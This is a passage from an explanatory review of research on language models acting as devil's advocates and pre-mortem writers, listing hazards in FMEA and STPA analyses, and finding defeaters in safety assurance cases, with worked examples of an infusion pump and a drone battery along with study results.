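Students who used the agent edited significantly more ideas than those who only reflected, but not significantly more than those who read the written prompts. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from thinking about who might object, with or without an AI. The agent may have helped students make bigger changes. Five of its users rewrote a total of six ideas, while the students with written prompts rewrote one and those who only reflected rewrote none. One of the five had planned a chatbot to answer every question. After reading the agent's objection that older residents might not use computers or smartphones, the student changed the chatbot to pass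 people on to the city's call centre.

No independent judge scored the designs, so the extra edits may not have been improvements. Some students felt more confident because the agent had "tested" their ideas, but Han and Martelaro warn that invented objections can't replace the opinions of real residents. Students couldn't learn from the agent how many residents shared a concern or how much it mattered to them.

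Students could also mark parts of the design they didn't want the agent to challenge further, and 11 of the 15 did so. Several protected their plans to use a chatbot or other AI. This option kept students in control of the work, but it also let them shield the ideas they were most attached to, where confirmation bias would do the most harm. A safer tool might let users dismiss an objection only after reading it.

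### An objector with no opinion and nothing to lose

Before their experiment, Chiang and colleagues hoped that a model could present genuine opposing views without putting any group member at risk. The hope about risk is reasonable, since nobody has to be the unpopular objector, but it is harder to argue that the views are genuine when the software in their experiment assigned GPT-3.5 a side to attack in every case. The seniors in Lee's study noticed that GPT-4o's position shifted with the group's consensus, which made the model less credible to them.

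A model may even be less persuasive because it has nothing to lose. When a junior employee contradicts the people who control her bonus, they can infer that she means it, because she wouldn't take that risk for an opinion she didn't hold. A model risks nothing by objecting, so its objections don't provide that evidence. Han and Martelaro's agent partly avoids this problem by attributing each objection to people who might really hold it, and a design team can then ask those people. One student found some of the agent's points stereotypical but added that "there will definitely be people like this".

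None of these experiments compared a model with a human making the same arguments, whether as an assigned advocate or as a real dissenter. They show that groups often ignored the model, but can't show that it is a weaker dissenter than a person playing the role. Lee and colleagues propose comparing their AI with a second human junior, which would help answer that question.

A model with no opinion could still help by making a human dissenter feel less alone. One junior in Lee's study liked having the AI there because "It wasn't just me that had a different opinion". Juniors whose AI posted only its own counterarguments felt better about the discussion, but they sent no more messages and typed no more than they did without AI.

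*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) had more success in getting people to share what they knew. In the experiment, 138 groups of three people chose between three candidates for a faculty job. Everyone saw four facts about each candidate, and each member also had two facts that the others didn't. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by combining what they knew. Groups often fail at this kind of task because they spend their time on facts everyone already has.

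GPT-5 facilitated the discussion and was not told which candidate was best. After new messages, it scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate. Devil's advocate scored higher when people had agreed quickly without exploring alternatives. The software sent the highest-scoring intervention only if it scored above 70, and cancelled it if somebody posted a new message in the meantime. This avoids two problems with Chiang's earlier advocate, which challenged almost any analysis on the wrong side and sometimes replied too late.

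All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) without the facilitator. They did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) both when it messaged the whole group and when it messaged members privately (p = 0.022 for each, compared with no facilitator). Groups revealed an average of 1.7 privately held facts about the best candidate without the facilitator and 2.3 when it messaged everyone. The average was only 1.9 when it messaged members privately, an increase that could be due to chance.

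Most participants encountered the devil's advocate, but nearly all of them also received summaries. Córdova and colleagues did not test the interventions separately, so the devil's advocate may have contributed little. The benefit is also hard to interpret because a group counted as a failure if only two of its three members chose the best candidate. Both versions of the facilitator made unanimous votes much more likely, so some of the improvement may have come from a third member joining two who were already right.

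## Failure scenarios and pre-mortems written by a model

A model can write a pre-mortem from the plan alone, whereas a devil's advocate in a group chat has to wait until somebody says something it can oppose. A team can therefore read the pre-mortem's list of reasons for failure before anyone has started defending the plan. The list is useful if enough of its reasons are real, it includes the serious ones, and people act on it. Researchers have mostly measured whether the reasons are real.

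### The procedure, step by step

The plan below and the causes and scores in the table are fictional. A hospital wants to install new software on 60 infusion pumps so that they show the remaining battery time more accurately. Technicians will update 20 pumps a night for three nights while the pumps charge in a storeroom. Each morning they will test one pump and return all 20 to the wards.

1. State the plan. The prompt gives the plan in full, along with any evidence the hospital has, such as the age of each battery and recent fault reports. It also says what success means, in this case that no pump stops while its display still shows time remaining.
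2. Assert that the plan failed. For example: "It is 1 June. The hospital has withdrawn the update after a serious incident. Explain what went wrong."
3. Generate causes several times. Five separate sessions write six causes each, and none has access to the others' lists. Klein's teams also write alone before anyone speaks.
4. Merge the lists. Someone combines causes that describe the same problem and keeps apart any that need different fixes. The 30 causes might shrink to 12.
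5. Rank the causes. People who know the wards score each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores.
6. Turn the main causes into changes and warning signs. A warning sign is something that staff would notice early if the cause were real.

| Cause | Severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection | Change to the plan | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
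| The software assumes a new battery, so it overstates the time left on old ones | 8 × 5 × 7 = 280 | Try the update on the five oldest batteries first | A pump stops while showing ten minutes left |
| The update resets the alarm volume | 7 × 3 × 6 = 126 | Record each pump's settings before the update and compare them afterwards | A setting has changed overnight |
| Pumps in use on the wards miss their night | 4 × 7 × 3 = 84 | Tick off serial numbers | Fewer than 60 ticks after the third night |

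The scores come from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method in which engineers list the ways each part or step could fail. They call the product of the three scores the risk priority number. A rare disaster can rank too low by this number. Scores of 10, 2 and 4 multiply to 80, which would put a possible death below the pumps that miss their update. Every cause with a high severity score is therefore worth discussing, whatever its risk priority number.

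The second step matters because models rarely point out problems unless asked. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested whether 15 models would notice flawed premises. Without a prompt to look for errors, they seldom did, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, did so only 4% of the time. They did much better when told to check. If a manager asks a model to tidy up the pump plan, it may therefore not mention old batteries, even if it would list them first in a pre-mortem.

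But "the plan failed" is also a premise, and it is false if the plan is sound. A model that rarely questions premises will explain a good plan's failure as readily as a bad one's.

Merging hazard lists from several models is hard because the models may describe the same hazard in different words. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they built a tool to compare such lists. Their first version matched items by their labels, so it reported 100% disagreement whenever the models had given the same part of a system different names. The next version counted two items as a match if the words they shared made up at least 40% of the distinct words across the two. Software that compares meanings found 43–61 percentage points more matches than this version did, though some of those may be false. For example, "the display overstates battery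 life" and "ageing cells run out early" have no words in common, but a person would immediately merge them.

A model tends to produce the same ideas in each session. A cause may appear in all five sessions only because it is common in the model's training text, so it is not necessarily more likely than one that appears once.

### Human lists and model lists

The most favourable comparison for models comes from construction. Nyqvist, Peltokorpi and Seppänen (2024), in *Can ChatGPT exceed humans in construction project risk management?*, gave GPT-4 and 16 professionals from Finnish construction companies the same fictional project in the spring of 2023. The project was to renovate a 1930s health centre in a crowded part of Helsinki, at a fixed price and within a year, while part of the building stayed open to patients. GPT-4 and each professional listed the risks, analysed the most critical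 ones and explained how to control them.

Nineteen professionals then reviewed the answers without knowing that an AI had taken part. Each received GPT-4's answer and two randomly chosen human ones. GPT-4 averaged 8.6 out of 10 and the humans 5.7, and no human's average exceeded GPT-4's. GPT-4 led by 8.2 to 6.1 on identifying risks, and by more on analysing and controlling them.

The written comments were less favourable. Reviewers praised the breadth of GPT-4's list, but several said it would fit almost any project, and one found some of its measures extremely hard to carry out. Another reviewer complained that the list didn't address whether people could use the premises during the work or whether those outside the site would be safe. Both omissions are significant for a health centre that stays open during the renovation.

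All the reviewers scored the same single GPT-4 answer, while each human answer got only two or three reviews. The professionals were also volunteers answering a questionnaire, and some wrote very little. GPT-4's answer looked better to the reviewers than the professionals' answers did, but nobody carried out the project, so the scores can't show which answer would have prevented more trouble. GPT-4 gave its own answer 10 out of 10 for identifying risks, while the human reviewers gave it 8.2, so it is unwise to let a model grade its own pre-mortem.

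Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared GPT-4's evaluation of a plan with the reasons for failure that students had given for the same plan in an actual pre-mortem. The comparison was a qualitative case study and a first step. Similarity alone wouldn't show much about how useful the model is. If it repeats the students' reasons, it saves time but adds nothing, and someone still has to check whether any extra reasons it gives are real.

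Research on decision objectives suggests what else to look for. Before choosing between options, decision analysts list what an organisation is trying to achieve, and a forgotten objective can spoil a decision much as a forgotten risk can. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025) describes a study in which Jay Simon and Johannes Ulrich Siebert compared lists from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2 with lists that professional analysts had made for six published studies, and rated the models' lists on nine criteria.

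The individual objectives were often reasonable, but the lists were incomplete and redundant. They also included "means objectives", which matter only because they lead to something else, despite instructions to leave them out. In the pump plan, "train the technicians" would be a means and "no patient misses a dose" an end. A failure list can have the same fault. "Poor communication" and "a nurse doesn't know which pumps have the new software" may be two stages of one failure, and a team that counts them separately will think it has found more failures than it has.

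Simon and Siebert got smaller and better organised lists by combining step-by-step reasoning with a round of expert-style critique and revision. They still recommend that people refine the result. Ralph Keeney, a pioneer of this kind of analysis, judged two of the AI lists "better than most individuals could create" but unfit to use as they stood.

### Hazards that models invent or miss

In hazard analysis, researchers can sometimes compare a model's output with an existing expert list of hazards. They can then count both the false alarms and the real hazards the model missed.

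Models do best when they have the right documents. In *From Documents to Database* (2025), Granite-3-8B, a small IBM model, listed the parts that can fail in 12 types of industrial equipment. With a complete reference document for each type, 99% of its entries matched the experts' lists, and it found 84% of the experts' entries. The share of its entries that matched was up to 20 times as high with documents as without them. But naming the parts that can fail is one of the easier steps in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and the documents described the equipment being tested.

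Explaining why something fails is harder. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes reports on engine faults. Without the failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in its prompt, the model covered 34% of the causal chains in the FMEA. Adding the FMEA to the prompt raised coverage to 71%, so the model still omitted 29% of the chains. About 12% of its output was hallucinated, mostly references to sensors that had no part in the analysis.

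*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) collects less encouraging rates from earlier work. Qi and colleagues had four leading models produce hazard and operability studies, in which engineers ask how each flow or setting in a plant might deviate from its design. Only 19–37% of the scenarios were valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that about half of the unsafe control actions written by GPT-4 needed correction by an expert. Diemert and Weber found that 64% of a model's responses contained at least some useful information. These figures measure different things, and newer models would probably do better on all of them.

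"Unsafe control actions" is a term from Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding accidents that can happen when every part works as designed. Engineers list a system's controllers, such as a nurse or a pump's software, and the commands each can give. For each command, they ask whether it could cause harm if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it shouldn't, gave it at the wrong moment, or kept it up for too long or too short a time.

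Tetteh and colleagues' STPA tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error, so it doesn't rely on a model to remember all these questions. The model must either describe an unsafe action in each slot or explain why none applies. With four types of error, five controllers with six commands each would give 120 slots. With models from five companies, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

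These numbers depend largely on the size of the form, so a list of 183 needn't describe a more dangerous system than a list of 45. The form also can't prevent every omission, because the model writes the list of controllers freely. If it leaves out the technician who changes the pump's battery, the form will have no slot for what happens when she fits the wrong one. Tetteh and colleagues warn of other faults typical of such tools, including citations of safety standards that don't exist and requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Their software checks for these faults. If errors remain, it won't produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding it.

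The researchers also found signs that stronger models miss less. When the tool analysed its own design, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 26 of the 29 safety principles the researchers were looking for. A weaker pair covered 15. The researchers wrote the principles themselves, and their software checked for them by searching for key phrases, so a model could score a point by using the right words in a poor argument.

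Outside such tests, nobody knows how many hazards a list has missed. Siddique argues that this is inherent in safety work, because some failures come to light only in accidents years later, companies keep their incident records private, and five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for one system. Omissions are also much harder to notice than nonsense in a model's output.

### Why a list needs several scores

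A radiotherapy study shows that the length of a list of possible failures can be a poor guide to its value. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) examined the Radiation Planning Assistant, automated radiotherapy planning software from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Experts had already analysed it twice, finding 68 possible failures in one version and 290 in the full workflow. The new team of physicists, engineers and software developers wanted to know whether language models could add anything.

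The team followed much the same procedure as in the pump example, but did not announce that the software had failed. Each member worked alone with GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or one of two open models, using whatever prompts and documents seemed useful. The team pooled the results, removed duplicates and anything already in the earlier analyses, and scored the rest without looking at the scores the models had given.

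| | Number | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the models listed | 190 | 100% |
| Irrelevant or meaningless | 44 | 23% |
| Duplicates | 67 | 35% |
| New and understandable | 79 | 42% |
| New and high-risk | 3 | 2% |

The models produced 190 results, of which 79 were novel. The experts rated only three as high-risk, all about people assuming that somebody else had checked the plan. Those three might well justify the exercise, since a missed check in radiotherapy can injure a patient. But the total doesn't show how many results are high-risk, and another list of the same length might contain none.

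Plausibility should be scored separately from usefulness because a believable failure may already have a remedy. When the team showed its top ten to two groups of users in South Africa, both agreed that staff could come to think the software had checked everything, but both already had physicists and doctors who reviewed every plan. They were more concerned about somebody exporting the wrong version of a plan, which the team had ranked ninth. A scenario's usefulness depends on the hospital, and the people who work there are the best judges of it.

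Novelty is partly a matter of opinion too. In the top-ranked failure, a user skips the quality check, and one of the earlier analyses had listed "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues count theirs as new because it is caused by confusion about whose job the check is, while the earlier one was caused by too much trust in the software. A reader looking for new dangers rather than new fixes might disagree. The team also rejected "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as meaningless, although Klein designed the pre-mortem to solve that problem.

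The models were poor at ranking failures. Their average risk priority number was 110, against 36 from the experts, mainly because they rated failures as more severe (7.3 against 4.1) and harder to detect (5.4 against 2.8). Part of the gap arose because the team kept the higher score when two sessions described the same failure. But *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, also lists inconsistent scoring among the weaknesses of language models in FMEA. Siddique gives a reason to expect this, which is that a model can't score a failure properly unless it knows where the robot will work. A robot arm that moves unexpectedly, for example, is a low risk on a supervised assembly line but a critical one in the home of somebody with dementia.

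Nair and colleagues looked for new failures and didn't measure how many of the old ones the models would have missed. A single "quality" score, like the one in the Finnish study, has a similar gap, because a reader can reward a long list for its breadth without knowing what is missing.

Suppose a plan has five real flaws. One model lists 40 possible causes of failure, including four of the flaws, and another lists eight, including three. The first has a detection rate of 80% and the second 60%, but the first list contains 36 false alarms and the second only five. If each cause takes 15 minutes to check, the longer list takes ten hours and the shorter one two. The extra eight hours are worthwhile if the fourth flaw could kill a patient, but not if it would delay a delivery by a day.

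Measuring how well a pre-mortem detects flaws requires a plan whose flaws are already known. Gallop and colleagues used a historical case, the torpedo fuse, to test human teams. A historical case is riskier with a language model, which may recall the failure from its training data. An unpublished project, or a plan with deliberate mistakes in it, would make a fairer test.

### Who writes first

According to Farnam Street, a website about decision making, Klein thinks a pre-mortem can get team members competing to raise problems that nobody else has mentioned. A meeting can provide this competition, but even an excellent list of problems can't.

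A model might have predicted that the algorithm in Klein's air-campaign session would be slow. But it would have had no information about the developers' shortcut, and handing out a printed list of failure scenarios wouldn't have shown the developers that they could safely speak up. A team that skips the meeting because it already has a list may lose more than it gains.

Siddique argues that reading a model's list first can also narrow people's thinking, an effect he calls the competence shadow. The list influences which kinds of failure they consider relevant. Checking it takes time they could have spent looking for other failures, and he estimates that engineers would devote 60–70% of their effort to checking. Someone who thinks of a danger that isn't on the list may doubt her own judgement. Managers who have watched a model produce an analysis in minutes may also give the engineers less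 time.

In his model, these effects multiply. Suppose engineers working alone find 60% of the serious problems and a language model independently finds 40%. If the engineers work first and then combine their list with the language model's, together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76%. If they instead read the language model's list first, and its framing, the checking and their self-doubt leave them with 80%, 70% and 90% of their ability respectively, their own share falls to 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 30%. The combined share is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%, slightly less than the 60% they would have found without the language model.

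These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic, and Siddique's paper is theoretical, with no experiment. He estimated the 60–70% from general research on how people supervise automated systems. The 76% also assumes that people and models don't tend to miss the same problems. If they do, combining them helps less. The danger is still worth planning for. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

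The remedy is easy: the team completes Klein's version before looking at the model's list. This keeps the part of the exercise that gets people talking, and the model can still add failure scenarios nobody thought of. Zhi and colleagues found that late access to GPT-4o made writers who weren't rushed less one-sided, which gives this order some indirect support.

A team can give its own list to the model and ask what is missing, or run the model separately and merge the two lists. Sharing the list saves time on duplicates, but running the model separately seems safer, because a model that has read the team's list may divide up the problem the same way, just as people may follow the model's divisions. In either case, the team could score all the causes before finding out which came from the model, so that nobody dismisses or defers to a cause because of its source.

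### Models that check machine-made plans

Researchers can test foresight more precisely when a model writes the plan and a simulator carries it out. For *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects and had six models write plans for 100 cooking tasks. Some failures were immediate, such as trying to pick up an egg while already holding a bowl. Others were latent, where every step worked but the result was bad. For example, a cook who cuts raw chicken on a board and then uses the unwashed board for salad can make somebody ill.

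Latent failures are the ones a pre-mortem should catch, and the researchers tried two ways of preventing them. In self-criticism, the model wrote a complete plan, reviewed it against a checklist and corrected it. In step-by-step foresight, it predicted the effects of each action before adding it to the plan, looked for hazards, and changed the action if necessary. These are the average numbers of failures per plan:

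| Model and type of failure | No check | Self-criticism | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, all | 2.86 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4, latent | 1.11 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, all | 3.70 | 2.16 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, latent | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all | 2.47 | 3.01 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, latent | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

Foresight was clearly better overall. With it, 54% of GPT-5.4's plans were free of errors, compared with 35% after self-criticism and 13% with no check. But for the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Opus, most of this advantage came from having fewer immediate failures. The methods did about equally well on latent failures, which appeared in slightly more plans with foresight than after self-criticism (17 against 14 for GPT-5.4, and 20 against 16 for Opus). For a good model with a decent checklist, a pre-mortem on a finished plan may therefore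 catch hidden problems about as well as checking every step. The weaker Gemini 3 Flash, however, made more mistakes after criticising itself than before.

Lu and colleagues also tested the parts of the foresight prompt separately. When GPT-5.4 only tracked where everything was and what state it was in, latent failures didn't fall (1.13 per plan). When it only checked for hazards, they halved to 0.55. The prompt apparently has to ask what could go wrong, not just what each step will change. Showing the model examples of latent failures beforehand also lowered the number per plan, to 0.64.

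PreFlect, a system for AI agents that search the web and use other tools, also draws on past failures. To build it, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an agent try each of a set of tasks three times, and picked out the tasks with both successes and failures. A model compared the good and bad attempts and sorted the planning mistakes into types. After some manual tidying, three types remained: not checking an answer against every condition in the task, choosing the wrong tool, and reading sources too superficially. Before acting on a new plan, the agent looks for these mistakes and revises the plan if it finds one.

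On GAIA, a test of practical research tasks, PreFlect solved 58.2% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 59.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than any other method in the comparison. The agents could also make a new plan when they got stuck, so not all of the gain comes from criticism in advance. Wang and colleagues warn that criticism not guided by past failures can introduce new mistakes. An organisation that keeps records of its failed projects could try the same approach by putting the recurring causes into the pre-mortem prompt, though the model may then search less thoroughly for other causes.

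In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied the pre-mortem to a model's own answers. They had models list the harms an answer could do, work out the consequences, and then answer in a way that avoided them. They tested small open models on requests that invite breaches of professional ethics in law, finance and medicine, and had other models rate the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. With Qwen-3-8B, the average rating fell from 3.12 to 2.02, compared with 2.39 for a prompt that only told the model to be safe. Every request in the test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would do well. A test of pre-mortem prompts has the same weakness if it only counts how many bad plans they stop.

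These three experiments are good evidence for adding foresight to a system that writes its own plans, but they provide much less evidence about human decisions. In SIMMER, the model that predicts a problem immediately changes the plan. A hospital manager who reads that the new software may overstate battery life has to believe the warning, find somebody to test the old batteries, and perhaps tell her boss that the update will be late. In Roose and colleagues' study, game developers wrote their own warnings about excessive complexity, but few scaled back their designs.

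Forecasting is closer to the judgement managers have to make, and a pre-mortem prompt hardly helped with it. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a plain prompt with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude 3.5 models. The models gave probabilities for 100 events, such as whether the social network X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. Their average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227. The pre-mortem prompt improved the score by only 0.008, a difference that could easily be chance (adjusted p = 0.774). Prompts to criticise the forecast or list pros and cons made no significant difference either.

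The prompt also didn't reproduce the loss of confidence that Veinott's and Keysor's students showed after a pre-mortem. The models' forecasts were on average 13.4 percentage points from 50% with the plain prompt and 15.4 points from 50% with the pre-mortem prompt, so the exercise, if anything, made the forecasts slightly more confident.

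## Finding gaps in a written safety case

The reviewer of a plan has to imagine how it could fail. A safety case gives its reviewer more to work with because it sets out step by step why its writers think the system is safe enough, and the reviewer can attack each step separately. The number of steps makes this difficult. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

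### Claims, evidence and doubts

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with smaller claims branching below the top claim and evidence at the end of each branch. In the most widely used notation, rectangles stand for claims and circles for evidence, and a hollow diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet.

A tree like this contains only reasons to believe the top claim. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, point out that the people who judge such an argument are prone to confirmation bias. Eliminative argumentation tries to correct for this by adding doubts, called defeaters, to the tree. Engineers then try to remove each defeater with evidence or by changing the design. They become more confident as they remove defeaters, and they record any that remain as residual risks.

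Suppose a small drone's safety case claims that the battery charge is sufficient to complete the flight. The evidence is a monitor reading of 80%, and the inference is that 80% is enough for 20 minutes in the air. Eliminative argumentation has a name for a doubt about each part:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim may be false. A strong headwind might drain the battery early.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. If the monitor is badly calibrated, the true charge could be 60%.
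- An undercutting defeater breaks the step from the evidence to the claim. The reading may be correct, but an old battery at 80% might not last 20 minutes.

A reviewer who checks only whether the evidence is accurate will miss the old battery.

### The drone battery in detail

The claim about the drone's charge comes from the work on CoDefeater, a method for finding defeaters with language models that Usman Gohar, Michael Hunter, Robyn Lutz and Myra Cohen published in July 2024. Their example of a defeater was an uncalibrated battery monitor. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) lists five more for the broader claim that the battery will be adequate for the mission. The answers in the right-hand column illustrate what an engineer might offer.

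| The battery is adequate, unless... | What would answer the doubt |
|---|---|
| the monitor is uncalibrated | A recent comparison of its readings with a full discharge test |
| the battery comes loose in flight | A vibration test of the latch with the battery fitted |
| the pilot miscalculates the length of the mission | Planning software that works out the flight time independently |
| someone has configured the monitor wrongly | An automatic check of its settings before take-off |
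| interference stops the battery level from reaching the ground | A test in which the drone loses the signal and flies home by itself |
| the wind is stronger than expected | Test flights at the wind limit that land with charge to spare |

An answer can have defeaters of its own. If the engineers calibrated the monitor in a warm workshop but the drone flies in winter, the calibration record is no longer sufficient evidence. The process stops when nobody has a further doubt worth pursuing, or when the engineers mark one as "assumed OK". Any doubt marked this way is worth rechecking during review, because the engineers have stopped arguing about it.

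Even if engineers remove five of these six defeaters, the remaining one could be enough to bring the drone down. The list may also be incomplete, because eliminative argumentation tells engineers what to do with a doubt but doesn't guarantee that they will think of it. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI*, the first paper to propose using generative AI to look for defeaters, gave this as its reason.

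### Comparing a model with a published list

The easiest test is to take a safety case whose writers have already listed defeaters, hide the list, and see how much of it a model reproduces. Researchers have relied heavily on one case for this, which covers the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. The system must dump the particle beam before stray particles damage the machine. The published case has 509 nodes and 105 potential defeaters.

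Gohar and his colleagues tried CoDefeater on the collider and the drone. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a critical survey for NASA, describes the collider test. A model proposed defeaters for 58 propositions, and human assessors decided whether each published defeater had a complete match, a partial match or none. More than half had a complete match. The model also suggested some feasible defeaters that weren't among the published ones.

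In January 2024, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues began *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* with a quiz. They asked the model 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, such as what types of defeater exist. Two researchers rated the answers 1.40 on average, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and compared this to an A grade. Although the paper's title refers to creating defeaters, the quiz tested whether the model knew the notation. Graydon and Lehman point out that manuals containing the answers are online.

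In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues then tested the model on nine fragments of real cases, eight from the collider and one from air traffic control. The fragments had 20 published defeaters in total. The prompt explained the notation and told the model to go through the elements one at a time, decide whether each could have a defeater, and say which type. Some versions included an example (a light turns on, unless the bulb is defective), a description of the system, or both.

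Software compared the output with the published defeaters in three ways. String matching checks for the same characters, BLEU measures overlap in short runs of words, and cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts. Two people with at least two years' experience of the notation also rated how reasonable the defeaters were, from 1 (totally) to 5 (not at all).

| Prompt | String match | BLEU | Cosine | Reasonableness (lower is better) |
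|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example, no description | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| Example only | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| Description only | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 3.89 |

The prompt with the highest string-matching score produced the least reasonable defeaters. Cosine similarity ranked the most reasonable set first, but by only 0.01. Four prompts are too few to establish how similarity relates to quality, and none of these scores measures the share of flaws the model found. A fragment could score 0.6 whether the model found most of the flaws or described the wrong ones in similar words. For example, "unless the monitor is uncalibrated" is a defeater, but the nearly identical string "unless the monitor is calibrated" is not.

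The published lists are also imperfect answer keys. In one collider fragment, the claim is that a signal will arrive in less than 100 microseconds, and one of the four defeaters is that it takes longer. This only denies the claim, so a model that reproduces it has not found a reason the claim might be false. Another fragment lists one defeater twice in the same words.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4 Turbo may have seen the collider and air traffic cases in training. Both appeared in 2023, and its training data extends into that year. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the model wouldn't have seen most of the fragments in the format they used. However, converting a diagram to text and relabelling its parts does little to disguise distinctive content, such as a sentence about beam permits.

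Scoring models against the flaws that a safety case's writers listed can rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose a safety case has 20 real flaws and its writers listed ten of them. One model finds three of those ten and eight that the writers missed. Measured against the list, its detection rate is 30% and eight of its 11 objections look like false alarms, but it has found 55% of the real flaws and raised no false alarms. A second model has memorised the published case and reproduces nine of the ten listed flaws and nothing else. Its detection rate against the list is 90%, although it has found only 45% of the real flaws and might find hardly any in a new case.

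Using an unpublished case would remove the second model's advantage. To score the first model fairly, experts have to judge every objection that isn't on the list.

### Asking the developers

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), experts judged the model's objections, known as defeaters. GPT-4 generated 171 of them for parts of two industrial cases, one for the collider and one for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026), which reused the data, describes three kinds of prompt: one gave background information, one asked for generic doubts, and one asked for doubts specific to the context.

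Reviewers split each defeater into what was wrong, where in the argument the problem was and why it mattered. They gave each part 0 if it was missing or didn't comply, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One defeater for the collider was that the system relied totally on its beam loss monitors. It scored 2 for "what" and 2 for "where", because it pointed to a particular claim, but 1 for "why", because the only reason given was that the monitors might fail.

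The developers of the two safety cases confirmed 25% of the defeaters, about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. Viger (2025), in a talk also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, adds that about 52% were concrete in all three parts and only about 5% were hallucinated beyond repair. So more than a quarter of the defeaters were concrete, but the developers did not confirm them. These probably take longer to dismiss than obvious nonsense.

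Several of the researchers had also helped write the published collider case, so they knew it well but were not independent judges of what it lacked.

Eight practitioners then used the tool while developing safety cases, and added about 32% of the defeaters it generated. Viger reports that about 23% of the defeaters came only from the humans and about 30% only from the model. If both figures are shares of one total, both sides found the remaining 47% or so, and the humans would have missed about 30% without the model. This is the best evidence that a model can find defeaters that humans miss, though it comes from eight people, and nobody knows how many flaws neither side found.

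The practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after their own first pass. This fits Siddique's argument that reading a model's list first narrows what engineers then look for.

Viger also argues that even an unreliable model is relatively safe to use for finding defeaters. If an engineer asks whether a car's automatic brakes are safe at night, a model might say yes and cite infrared sensors that the car doesn't have. Believing this would make her wrongly confident, whereas an invented defeater would raise a false doubt, which she would probably discover when she tried to answer it. The argument holds as long as she has time to check and nobody treats a long list of answered doubts as proof that the list was complete.

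### Newer models and missing documents

Yu and colleagues tested four later models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on four published cases. Each model reviewed each case for comprehensibility, correct structure, clarity and the strength of the argument, with three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, which made 960 reviews. One of the researchers then rated all of them. These are the usefulness scores for criticising the argument and finding defeaters, from 1 (totally useful) to 5 (not useful):

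| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step instructions | Instructions and a sample review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.55 | 3.45 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.85 | 3.20 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.40 | 2.70 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.15 | 3.55 | 3.55 |

Detailed instructions clearly helped. On a separate scale for quality of explanation, the reviews written with a sample scored between 1.1 and 1.3, close to perfect. They were specific about what was wrong, where and why, but the problems were often not worth raising.

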